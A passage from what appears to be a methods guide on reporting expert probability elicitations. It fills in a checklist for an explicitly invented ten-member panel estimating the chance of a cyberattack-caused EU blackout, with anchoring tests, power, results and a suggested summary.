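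Readers also need enough detail to repeat the tests, which they could not do for the METR staff poll because only its averages are public. The checklist below covers the essentials and is filled in for an invented panel. The letters A to J hide the members' names, but colleagues may still recognise someone by an unusual answer, so members should agree to publication before they take part.

| What to report | Entry for the invented panel |
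|---|---|
| Exact wording | "What is the probability that, before 1 January 2030, a cyberattack will cut off electricity to at least one million people in the European Union for 24 hours or more?" Members typed percentages into empty boxes: lowest, highest, best guess. |
| Who took part | The analyst invited 13 people. Two declined and one left before the first session. No answers excluded. |
| What members had seen | All ten had read a report that gives 30 per cent. The briefing and the other members' answers came after the first round. |
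| First private answers, A to J (%) | 30, 45, 20, 35, 30, 40, 50, 30, 35, 40 |
| Second private answers, A to J (%) | 30, 40, 25, 35, 35, 40, 45, 30, 35, 35 |
| Tests planned before the first session | (1) Random high and low numbers on six new questions. (2) Spread of the first answers compared with five companion questions. (3) The same spread compared with within-person noise. All in log-odds, one-sided, at the 5 per cent level. |
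| Power | (1) About 80 per cent at *w* = 0.2. (2) About 45 per cent at *w* = 0.4. (3) About 25 per cent at *w* = 0.5. |
| Results | (1) *w* = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.52. (2) Spread 0.39, *p* ≈ 0.09, not significant. (3) Noise 0.40, *p* ≈ 0.5, not significant. |
| Correction | The first-round average is 35 per cent. Removing the report's influence gives 37 to 41 per cent for *w* between 0.28 and 0.52. |
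| Effective number of experts | About 1.5, if *w* is 0.4, the report's typical error is twice an expert's own, and the errors are otherwise independent. |

Leaving out any of the three results would make the report misleading. Readers who saw only the two spread tests might conclude that the panel was not anchored, while those who saw only the random-number test might assume that members had given the published 30 per cent a weight of exactly 0.40.

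The analyst should keep 35 per cent as the main figure, because its gap from 30 is too small to justify the noise that the correction would add. A fair summary would be: "Ten experts who had all read a report giving 30 per cent estimated 35 per cent on average. Without the report, they might have said around 40. Their agreement adds little to the evidence in the report."
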